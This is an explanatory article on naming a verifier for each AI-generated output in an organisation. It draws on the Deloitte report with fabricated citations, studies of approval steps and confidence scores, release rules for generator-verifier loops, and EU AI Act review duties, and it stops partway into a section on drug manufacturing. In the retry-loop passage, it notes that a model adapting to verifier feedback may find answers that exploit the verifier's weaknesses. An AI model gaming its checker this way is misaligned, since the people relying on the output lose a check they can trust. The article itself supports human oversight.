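# Assigning a named verifier to each AI-generated output in an organisation

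## What it means to name a verifier for a model's output

Naming a verifier for an AI model's output means deciding, before the model produces anything, who or what will check the result and can keep it out of use. The verifier can be a person, an automated test, a software tool, a review step or another model. Organisations now use language models to draft letters, reports, software, records and decisions. A model's wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so the verifier needs something to compare them with, such as a source document or the knowledge of someone in the field. Long before AI, banks, airlines and software contractors were deciding in advance who checks the work that could do the most damage.

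### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the computer system behind automatic penalties for people on income support. The fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and DEWR put it online on 14 August, according to a department statement printed by the news site Region.

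Eight days later a journalist emailed the department about suspect citations (DEWR, 2025). They included two books that their supposed author never wrote (Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages), a journal article that nobody could find, and a real article under a false title. A follow-up on 27 August concerned a quotation from a federal judge (DEWR, 2025). Deloitte had misspelt the judge's name and attributed the words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, identified the person who found the faults as Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University. Nobody had assigned Rudge to check the report. He had come across a book credited to a colleague, well outside her field, and knew at once that something was wrong.

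Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance (2025). DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing program code. But just before delivery, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, for two tasks it regarded as publishing chores. It asked a model to complete the source list and draft citations according to a style guide, and it had a model shorten an existing summary of a federal court case.

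There is little record of who checked the results. Deloitte wrote that its staff had training on the importance of "reviewing all outputs against source materials", and that a review took place, fixed some errors and missed others. It did not give the reviewer's name or role in the letter. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, sent a letter of apology in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts may both be true if somebody looked over the citations without doing the review that the firm's policy called for, but the two letters do not establish this.

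DEWR had also looked at the footnotes. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults in the draft, all matters of form: broken links, stray spaces in web addresses, and missing or misplaced page numbers. Whoever compiled the list had evidently opened some of the links, but that task gave them no reason to ask whether the cited books existed.

On 8 September a deputy secretary at DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, noting that the firm had acknowledged breaching its own policy on telling clients about AI use. According to a Greens press release (2025), the Department of Finance told senators that Deloitte had repaid the money. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that the firm's Chief Risk Officer directed a second review, done by hand without AI. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations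 stood. DEWR published the corrected version on 3 October, then replaced that version too on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The second review had apparently missed something. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December 2025 officials were still reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved government supplier.

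### The vocabulary of checking

An *output* is anything a model produces that someone or something will rely on. The 237-page Deloitte report therefore contained many outputs, including each completed citation and the shortened case summary, and any of them could be wrong while the others were right. The *producer* is the model together with the person who instructed it. The definition includes the person because an instruction can cause an error. For example, a model told to "complete" a citation with a missing detail may well make one up.

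The *verifier* decides whether an output may be used, and the *verdict* is the recorded decision: accepted, rejected or not verified. The last two are easy to confuse. After the scandal broke, DEWR staff checked the citations one by one and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required". They used "Review required" for works that do not exist, works they had failed to find, and real works with a wrong date. They described one invented book as "Unable to find this report" at one footnote and "this report does not exist" at another. When a verifier cannot find a cited book, the citation is not verified and somebody should keep looking. If they establish that the book does not exist, the verdict changes to rejected.

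*Release* is the moment after which people rely on an output, send it or execute it. For Deloitte, that was when it delivered the report to the department on 4 July. Correcting the report before then would have taken an afternoon of searching a library catalogue.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. The *false acceptance rate*, written *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. The *false rejection rate*, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Suppose a document has 200 citations, of which 20 are wrong. A verifier who accepts 8 of the wrong ones has a false acceptance rate of 8/20, or 40%. If the same verifier rejects 18 of the 180 correct ones, the false rejection rate is 18/180, or 10%. The document then goes out with 170 citations, of which 162, or just over 95%, are correct, even though the verifier missed 40% of the errors. The quality of what gets released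 is a poor guide to the quality of the check, because it also depends on how accurate the output was before checking.

An *escaped error* is one that every assigned verifier missed and that reached release. With *n* outputs, a share *e* of them wrong, and a single verifier with miss rate *a*, the expected number of escaped errors is *n* × *e* × *a*, which gives the 8 in the example. Adding a second verifier with the same miss rate would reduce this to 200 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 3, but only if the two verifiers' mistakes are unrelated, a property called *independence*. If both check a citation by asking whether it looks plausible, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed. For Deloitte's own review, *a* is unknown because the firm didn't say how many errors it caught or missed.

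### Checking, approving and answering

Verifying an output, approving its use and answering for it afterwards are three different jobs. A verifier checks the output against evidence. An approver also weighs timing, tone and cost, and may hold back a letter even if every fact in it is right. A verifier's rejection should stop release, but acceptance doesn't oblige anyone to release the output. The person who answers for the output explains it to the client, covers any losses and takes the blame, often without having read it closely.

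A sole practitioner may check an output, decide to release it and answer for it. In large organisations, these jobs tend to fall to different people. Deloitte's chief executive answered for the report, though it would be odd to expect her to have checked its footnotes. DEWR decided to publish it. No released letter identifies who was responsible for checking it. When the department learned of the false court quotation, its deputy secretary wrote to Deloitte: "I expect your personal assurance". That establishes who will answer next time, but not who will check the sources. In some fields, law or professional rules already assign one or more of these roles. An automated test or a second model can do only the checking and the mechanical part of blocking release.

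### What makes a verifier explicit

An *explicit verifier* must be named before the output is produced, know what to check, have the evidence to check it against, and be able to stop the output's release.

"Someone will look at it" meets none of these conditions, and most weak arrangements meet two or three. Deloitte's training told staff what to compare outputs with, and the team had its source list to hand, but no one is recorded as having that job for the two publishing tasks. DEWR's assistant director had the draft and enough time before the deadline for corrections, but was checking for formatting. The department's later table shows how much the second condition matters even when everyone is alert. Staff accepted an article by Mireille Hildebrandt at one footnote and marked it for review at another, where the note concerns the paper's preferred form of citation. They also accepted a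 2018 article by Terry Carney twice, under two different journals, so one acceptance is almost certainly wrong. Without a written standard specifying whether to check that the work exists or that every detail of the reference is right, two careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same line.

An explicit assignment for the Deloitte citations might have worked like this. Before anyone runs the prompt, the manager names a colleague who is not drafting the footnotes. The colleague finds each work in a catalogue or on the publisher's site, compares the author, title, year and page, and reads the cited page to see whether it supports the sentence. The colleague then records a verdict for each citation, and the partner cannot send the file while any is marked "rejected" or "not verified". These checks are simple and would take perhaps two days for a report of that length.

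### Older forms of the practice

Banks call their version maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters a payment or a change to a customer's details, and a second must authorise it before the system executes it. The software rejects an authorisation from the login that made the entry. The rule requires two different people but allows them to rely on the same information, so a forged invoice can fool both if the checker only looks at the maker's screen.

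US airlines must list the maintenance tasks that could endanger an aircraft if done badly. These are called required inspection items, and a federal regulation, 14 CFR 121.371, governs who may inspect them. Inspectors need the right certificate, training and authorisation, and they work under the control of an inspection unit. They may not inspect their own work. The airline keeps a list of inspectors with their names, job titles and the inspections each may carry out. A companion rule, 121.369, prevents maintenance staff from overruling an inspector on their own authority, so the inspector's independence extends to the chain of command. Of the older practices, this one comes closest to an explicit verifier.

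For software, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines verification as checking whether the product of each development step meets the requirements for that step, and validation as checking whether the system serves its intended use. Independent verification and validation has three parts. Technical independence means that people outside the development team form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and financial independence means that the developer does not control that organisation's budget. Having a model check its own work in a new chat window provides something like the bank's second login, but very little technical independence.

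### How often organisations do this now

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users build automations by joining boxes on a screen. The researchers traced paths of up to six steps from a language model in each template to see whether its output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email, and what stood in between. They found a human approval step in 167 templates (2.78%), only program logic in 2,509 (41.80%), and neither in 1,592 (26.52%). In the rest, they could trace no path to an action. Excluding those, only 3.9% of templates had a human approval step.

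The figure could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues counted a template as human-gated if any one of its paths had an approval step, even if other paths had none. But they looked for strong signs such as "wait for approval" and ignored words like "review". A template that saves a reply as an email draft also leaves a person to send it, but has no approval step to detect. They also caution that public templates lean towards tutorials and demonstrations.

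Program logic can be a verifier, though it often checks the wrong thing. In one template that Tang and colleagues describe, a model extracts figures from invoices, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and consults a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve or archive them. The code does not fully validate the figures against the original invoice, so a misread total in the right format could pass. Another template sends a model's draft to a human approver, who can approve or reject it, and refers the case to a manager if the approver doesn't respond. The approver can stop the draft from being released, but whoever sets up the template must still tell them what to check and what to check it against.

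For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners about agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps with the help of tools. Of the 306 people who responded in 2025, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot, and 31 of those answered an optional question on checking methods. Of these 31, 74% reported using human methods, 52% model-based ones and 39% both. With so few answers, the human figure could be between about 57% and 86% from sampling error alone, and the respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and events.

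Pan and colleagues write that 74% of the agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the wording of their survey question weakens this claim more than the sample size does. They asked which methods gave respondents confidence that the system consistently produced high-quality outputs. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers cannot establish which one they mainly relied on. Human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Model-based methods included model judges and self-consistency checks, which compare a model's repeated answers with one another. The 20 interviews are better evidence of how teams combine these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human review, for instance by sending experts the low-confidence outputs and a random share of the high-confidence ones.

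The percentages are compatible because Tang and colleagues counted approval steps in the designs of shared templates, while Pan and colleagues counted teams that use human judgement anywhere in their quality control. If a company's agent emails customers directly and an expert reads fifty of the emails every Friday, the company's team would be in the 74%. An n8n template of the same system would have no approval step before the email is sent, so it would not be in the 2.78%.

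## Listing the outputs and deciding how much checking each needs

### The register

An organisation needs to know what its models produce before it can assign verifiers. The *register* lists each type of output with its verifier. It is safer to start with the letters, figures, records and payments that people rely on, and trace back to where a model was used, than to ask staff which jobs they use AI for. Asking staff might well have missed Deloitte's faulty citations, since the team regarded citations as a publishing chore.

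Two outputs belong in the same row if the same things must be true of both and a mistake in either would do similar harm. A letter confirming a new address and a letter refusing a claim may come from the same model and prompt, but a wrong refusal can cost a client thousands of euros, so the refusal letter gets its own row.

Four rows from the register of an invented insurance broker might look like this:

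| Output | Producer | User | What must be true | Worst plausible error | Reversible? | Verifier | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client letter | Drafting model; claims handler | Client | Name, amount and deadline match the client file | Client misses a deadline and loses a claim | Sometimes, if the client hears in time | M. Okafor, claims | J. Lind |
| Code change | Coding model; developer | Online premium calculator | Premiums match the approved price list | Thousands of customers pay the wrong premium | Mostly: restore the old code, refund customers | Automated tests, then P. Novak | S. Iyer |
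| Meeting summary | Summarising model; organiser | Staff, including absentees | Decisions, names and dates match the recording | Someone acts on a decision that nobody took | Usually | H. Brandt, chair | T. Weiss |
| Payment instruction | Invoice-reading model; accounts clerk | Bank | Payee, account and amount match the contract and invoice | Money goes to a fraudster | Rarely | L. Moreau, treasury | K. Adeyemi |

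The fourth column takes the most thought because the verifier uses it to know what to look for and where. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where every change by a model arrives in a valid format. As with the n8n invoices, a valid format doesn't show that the content is correct, so the broker's entry for code is "premiums match the approved price list" rather than "valid file".

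The timing of a check depends partly on whether an error can be reversed. People who attended a meeting can correct its summary the next morning, so the chair could check it after it is circulated. Money transferred to a fraudster is seldom recovered, so the verifier needs to approve or reject a payment before it is released. A deputy does the check when the verifier is away or is the person who instructed the model.

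### Outputs that feed other outputs

Some outputs are used only within the organisation. For example, one model may summarise a client's phone call, and another may draft a letter from the summary. If a wrong date in the summary is copied into the letter, comparing the two won't reveal the error. Either the summary needs its own row in the register, or the letter's verifier has to check the letter against the recording.

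*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for how strong a check on such inputs should be. A stronger check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than *λ*(1 − *g*)*μ*(*ρ*₂ − *ρ*₁), where *λ* is the loss from a wrong result, *g* is the chance that the step adds an error of its own, *μ* is the chance that its input is already wrong, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the shares of inherited errors that the weaker and stronger checks remove. Suppose a wrong letter costs €200, the drafting model adds an error 3% of the time, and 4% of call summaries are wrong. Catching 90% of the summary errors instead of 50% is then worth about €3.10 more per letter. If only 0.5% of summaries are wrong, it is worth 39 cents more. Checking inputs does not catch errors that the drafting model adds.

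Errors build up when a step reuses its own earlier output, as when a model updates a client's case summary after every call by rewriting the previous version. Without a check, every summary eventually contains an error, because errors are added and never removed. The same mathematical model gives the long-run share of wrong summaries as *g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*). If each update adds an error 4% of the time (*g* = 0.04), a check that removes half of the inherited errors (*ρ* = 0.5) keeps the share at 7.7%, and one that removes 90% (*ρ* = 0.9) keeps it at 4.4%. These figures come from a simplified theory, and real mistakes may be harder to spot once several versions have repeated them.

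### When a check pays

A check costs money whether or not it finds anything. Leaving aside legal duties to check, which apply whatever the sums come to, it pays for itself when

*p*(1 − *a*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*rk*

The left side of the rule is the average loss that a check prevents. The error rate *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong before checking, *a* is the verifier's false acceptance rate, so 1 − *a* is the share of wrong outputs the verifier catches, and *L* is the loss from one escaped error. The right side is the cost of checking, including needless rework. Here *c* is the cost of the check itself, *r* is the verifier's false rejection rate, and *k* is the cost of the rework when the verifier rejects a correct output.

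Suppose the broker sends 1,000 client letters a week and 5% of them are wrong. The verifier misses 20% of the wrong letters and rejects 5% of the correct ones. A wrong letter that reaches a client costs €200, a check costs €4 and a needless rewrite costs €10. Checking a letter prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × €200 = €8. The check and any needless rewrite cost an average of €4 + 0.95 × 0.05 × €10, or about €4.48, so the broker should check every letter. In an average week the verifier catches 40 of the 50 wrong letters, and the broker is about €3,525 better off than if it had checked none.

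If a better model brings the error rate down to 1%, the benefit falls to €1.60 a letter while the cost stays at about €4.50, so checking every letter no longer pays. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.8%.

The rule leaves out the cost of correcting letters that the verifier was right to reject. If each correction takes €10 of work, the benefit in the first example drops by 40 cents to €7.60. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in its mathematical model of a worker who may hand a task to AI. In that model too, small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the worker's best choice between checking and not checking.

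Manufacturers have for decades used a simpler version that assumes a perfect inspector, so *a* and *r* are zero and a check pays when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. In *Out of the Crisis*, the quality expert W. Edwards Deming argued that under certain conditions a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists these conditions, which include a final test that any product with a defective part will fail. The factory therefore finds every defective part and knows what it cost. The broker's €200 is partly a guess because letters have no such test, and some clients never notice a mistake while others leave without saying why.

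### Where the rule goes wrong

If the worst error in a register row would ruin the firm, it should check every output in that row, however rare the error. Average losses are a bad guide here. Suppose one payment instruction in a million would send €3 million to the wrong account. With the same verifier, a check prevents an average loss of €2.40 and costs more than €4, so by the rule the broker should skip it. But if the broker has €1 million in reserves, the first bad payment would close the business.

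The broker also can't learn from experience that an error rate is one in a million. After *n* correct outputs in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence, so 3,000 correct payments show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. For the client letters, just over 100 correct ones in a row would suggest that the error rate is below the 2.8% break-even point, provided the person checking them misses nothing. Until a firm has estimates of *p* and *a*, for instance from planted errors, it should check every output and use the results to estimate them.

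The rule's answer also depends on whose losses *L* includes. The €200 is what a wrong letter costs the broker. If one wrong letter in ten also costs a client a €5,000 claim, the average loss to everyone is €700 per wrong letter. Checking then pays even at a 1% error rate, because it prevents an average of €5.60 of loss per letter for about €4.50. Individual reviewers spend the time checking but bear hardly any of the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that shallow review becomes a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. Computing power makes automation cheaper, while slow feedback and scarce expertise make checking more expensive, so firms have a growing incentive to release unchecked work and let hidden risks accumulate. That is a prediction from an economic model,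 but a firm that counts only its own losses in *L* faces the same kind of pressure.

### Checking all, some or none

So far the broker has treated every letter alike. It could instead check a random sample, or only the letters that a *confidence score* flags as doubtful. Such a score estimates how likely an output is to be right. Suppose a useful score flags 300 letters a week and these contain 35 of the 50 wrong ones, while a useless score flags 300 at random. With the other figures unchanged, the weekly cost of escaped errors, checks and needless rewrites comes to:

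| Option | Letters checked | Wrong letters sent | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every letter | 1,000 | 10 | €6,475 |
| Check a random 10% | 100 | 46 | €9,648 |
| Check what a useful score flags | 300 | 22 | €5,733 |
| Check what a useless score flags | 300 | 38 | €8,943 |
| Release without review | 0 | 50 | €10,000 |

Using the useful score is the cheapest option because it splits the letters into two groups with error rates on either side of the break-even point, nearly 12% for the flagged letters and 2% for the rest. But the organisation would send out more than twice as many wrong letters as it would if it checked everything, which would be hard to defend if the errors mainly hurt clients.

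Checking a random sample protects few clients, but the broker can use it to estimate the error rate. Samples are less informative about a single long document. Suppose a report has 200 citations, one of them invented, and a colleague checks ten at random. The colleague has a 95% chance of missing the invented one. If 20 are wrong, the chance that all ten pass is still about a third. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models how much a passed spot check should raise confidence in the whole document. In its model, the same number of checks provides less evidence as the document grows, and a pass is especially unreliable when errors are sparse.

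Whether to route outputs by confidence score depends on how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested eight scores on 10,705 answers from a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, which answered 81% of the questions correctly. For each score, they looked for a threshold above which at least 95% of the answers were right, and counted how many answers cleared it. When the model stated its confidence along with its answer, no threshold met the target. When the same model judged the answer in a separate call, 0.5% of answers cleared the threshold. The best score came from a small classifier that uses the model's internal state and was trained on about 75,000 graded answers. With that score, 62.1% of answers cleared the threshold.

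The model's stated confidence had looked good on a common test of calibration. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. But a model that is right 81% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by putting 81% on every answer, which doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Gemma came close to this, with only eight different scores, clustered near its average accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the company Egen AI, used one small model, and about 98% of the answers came from a single reading-comprehension test. A larger model's scores may be better at identifying its mistakes.

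The evidence on other models is mixed. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence score across seven models that graded students' answers, and found self-reported confidence the best calibrated. But with a 5% limit on errors, only about 11% to 20% of the grades qualified for release in the best runs. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models a narrow task that involved judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no useful relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Choosing the most accurate model does not solve this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A firm therefore has to test a score on its own outputs, with known right answers, before relying on it to skip checks. Alves and Vermeersch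 also advise having people review some high-confidence answers, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do.

### Calibrating a rule for release without review

Many workflows return a doubtful output to the model with comments, and the model tries again. Retrying improves many answers, but it also gives wrong ones more chances to be accepted. If every letter a model drafts is wrong and the verifier has a 20% chance of accepting each, the chance that one is accepted within five attempts is 67%. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) points out that the problem can be worse when the model adapts to the verifier's feedback, because it may find answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

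Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to decide which answers from such a loop can go out without a person looking at them. One model answers a question, and a second scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it. The first can then revise, for up to ten rounds. A release rule has two settings, the score an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. The first answer to reach the score goes out, and if none does in time, a human expert takes over. Cho and Sun considered three scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and ten round limits, which makes 30 possible rules. Their method for choosing among them runs as follows:

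1. The organisation sets the largest share of wrong answers it will tolerate among those released, such as 5%. It also sets the risk it will accept of approving a rule that breaks this limit, such as 10%.
2. It draws pilot tasks from its normal work and gives each one of the three score thresholds at random. The models work on the task until an answer reaches the threshold or the tenth round ends.
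3. An expert marks every answer that reached its threshold as right or wrong, by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation also keeps a record of the tasks on which no answer passed, because it needs them to estimate how much work a rule would leave to people. The pilot stops after a number of expert judgments fixed in advance.
4. For each rule, the organisation counts the answers it would have released and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. One of 30 unsafe rules might look safe by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test than it would alone.
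5. Of the rules that pass, the organisation adopts the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If none passes, people continue to handle every task.

At these settings, approving a rule that allows all ten rounds takes 88 released answers if none has an error, or 128 if exactly one does.

Cho and Sun prove that this procedure has at least a 90% chance of choosing a rule that keeps to the 5% limit. The remaining risk, at most 10%, comes from an unusually lucky pilot. The limit applies to the average over all released answers, so the rule could still do badly on one kind of question or make a disastrous mistake on a single one. The proof doesn't depend on how either model works, but it assumes that the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same mix as later work, that both models and their instructions stay fixed, and that the experts' verdicts are the right standard.

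The method was tested on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with 1,000 set aside to test the chosen rules. In the calibration set, 53.6% of the answers were right after one round and 88.7% after ten. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions, and on average it released 2.5% of the test questions without review. With 5,000 judgments, the average was 24.17%, and the method nearly always chose the rule that required a perfect score and allowed ten rounds. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, but this estimate rests on only three wrong answers, because every repetition used the same 1,000 test questions and that rule released 250 of them.

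For comparison, Cho and Sun tried releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row, without expert judgments. At thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released answers to 76.9% to 86.9% of the questions, and between 5.72% and 8.17% of those answers were wrong. They say all four combinations of run length and threshold broke the 5% limit. The strictest released 769 answers, of which 44 were wrong, close enough to 5% that chance could explain the difference. Requiring several perfect scores in a row produced no errors but released answers to at most 1.3% of the questions.

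Retries can let errors through. In the calibration data for a subset of 1,676 difficult questions, 13.46% of the answers that passed a 0.90 threshold in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that first passed later. The method approved no rule for these questions at a 5% limit, even with 800 judgments. At a 10% limit, it approved one in 22 of 30 repetitions and released answers to 10.63% of the questions on average.

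Cho and Sun first graded the answers using the benchmark's own solutions and an automatic grader. Another AI model then reviewed the grades against the source reports, and a researcher settled the unclear cases. No financial experts judged the answers. The review changed more than half of the grades, almost all from wrong to right. If the reviewing model tends to make the same mistakes as the models it graded, the true error rate could be higher than 1.2%. Cho and Sun also left out 377 questions whose correct answers they could not establish, which an organisation can't do when a client is waiting for an answer.

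The number of judgments needed rises sharply as a rule's true error rate gets closer to the limit from below. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, and Cho and Sun prove that no other procedure with the same guarantees can avoid this increase, even by running the models more times. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 judgments and one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300.

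Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on volume. The rule saves a review on roughly a quarter of tasks, so if a judgment takes as long as an ordinary review, 5,000 judgments save as much time as they took only after about 20,700 further tasks. The broker, with 1,000 letters a week, would take almost five months to reach that point. An organisation that already checks every output could collect many of the judgments as part of that work.

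### When the tasks change

A release rule can stop working when the kind of work changes, even if the models stay the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a confidence threshold to keep errors below 10% and then changed the mix of easy and hard questions. In up to 47% of trials, the error rate for some group of questions exceeded the limit. They used small models and multiple-choice tests, so we can infer little about client letters from that figure. But the broker could easily have the same problem. If a storm brings in hundreds of complicated claims, there is no longer evidence that a threshold chosen on routine letters works.

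Choosing a new threshold may not restore the earlier reduction in checking. When Alves and Vermeersch tested their best score on six unfamiliar sets of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. Even with a threshold chosen for the new questions, they could release only 20.7% of the answers at the 95% target, a third of the earlier share.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that guarantees often failed when the calibration data came from a different source, and that switching the model could invalidate them even if the questions stayed the same. When a supplier updates a model, the organisation should therefore return the affected outputs to human reviewers until a new pilot is complete. To make that possible, the register needs to record the model versions, the instructions and the date of the last pilot for every output that goes out without review.

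Changes in the work itself are harder to spot, because nobody announces them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested ways of detecting them in models that sort cases into categories. When only the proportions of the categories changed, every detector that relied on the model's confidence or on the content of the inputs missed the change. A simple statistical test on how often the model chose each category detected 95% to 99% of the changes. The broker could similarly count its approvals, refusals and requests for more information each week, and have people check every letter again when the proportions change.

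## What laws and professional rules already require of the checker

For some outputs, a law or professional rule requires a check and often specifies who must do it. The break-even rule doesn't apply to these outputs, because it assumes that the organisation is free to decide whether to check. The organisation should fill in their rows of the register first. Most of these requirements are older than language models and apply to a document regardless of who or what drafted it.

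### Published text in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose their use of AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from certain police uses, they are exempt only if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

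An organisation can therefore comply by labelling the text, without checking it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its code of practice on AI-generated content that the label shows a text's artificial origin, not whether readers can trust it.

Whether the rule applies depends on the readers and the subject. In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) counts a text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. The rule does not cover private correspondence or internal documents. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic developments open to debate. The invented broker's client letters and meeting summaries therefore need no label, but an article on its website about storm damage that insurers refuse to cover probably does, unless someone reviewed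 it.

A report like Deloitte's would be harder to classify under the EU guidelines if it were published there. The guidelines exclude a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance, but DEWR put Deloitte's report on a public website, and it was about public administration.

Human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on its substance, and does so in practice. The European Commission does not count spelling and grammar checks, cursory approval, automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy as sufficient. In one of its examples of inadequate review, an AI system edits another system's articles and a human editor then skims the grammar. DEWR's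 list of broken links and stray spaces would also be inadequate, because it does not address the substance of the text.

The review also has to come after the last substantive use of AI. If a model rewrites or adds to the text after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Deloitte's team used its models for citations just before delivery, when people tend to think of a document as finished. A safer order is to complete every AI step, including translation and shortening, then review the text and lock the file.

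The person or company with editorial responsibility must be ultimately legally liable for the publication, and the public should be able to find their contact details easily. This can be a publishing company, so readers may never learn who did the review.

The voluntary code of practice adds some documentation. Media companies already bound by editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility, gives their role and contact details, and outlines the staff and measures devoted to review, but they don't have to document the review of each text. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that the documentation proposed in the first draft would be difficult to implement. The final version is easier to follow,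 but an organisation that keeps only these documents may be unable to prove that anyone read a particular article. It could also record the reviewer's name, the date and the version reviewed, which would take a minute.

The wording of the code could also mislead a signatory. Under the code, text needs a label if it has had no human review or editorial control and no one holds editorial responsibility for it. Read literally, this wording would let a company publish an unchecked article without a label by accepting responsibility for it. The Act exempts text only if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as the European Commission's guidelines confirm.

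National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The fines are for missing labels, so a false statement in a properly labelled article does not break the labelling rule, though it may break others.

### High-risk systems and biometric matches

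The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The broker's letter-drafting model would not normally count as high-risk, but a model that priced life or health insurance for individuals would.

*Article 26* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither a label nor a second model can replace this oversight, but the duty to assign an overseer does not require anyone to check every output. *Article 14* in the same edition requires the system's maker to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of *automation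 bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system produces.

The organisation must keep the automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk covered by the Act, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. Breaches carry the same maximum fine as a missing label. A log may record when the system scored a job applicant but not whether anyone looked at the score, so the verifier's verdict needs a separate entry.

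Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas that include many of the most likely uses.

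A second reviewer helps little if both reviewers misread the same blurred image. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that the second reviewer should do more than countersign, but the article does not specify whether they may see the first verdict. A second reviewer also increases false rejections. If each reviewer rejects 5% of true matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10% of true matches will fail to get both confirmations.

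Neither Article 26(2) nor Article 14(5) applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety legislation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 50(4) kept its original date, so a company may already need to label an unreviewed AI-generated article about hiring, even though the oversight duty for its hiring software is more than a year away.

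### Drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice rules require American drug manufacturers to have people approve the documents behind each product. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applied these rules to AI-written documents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April to a maker of homeopathic drugs.

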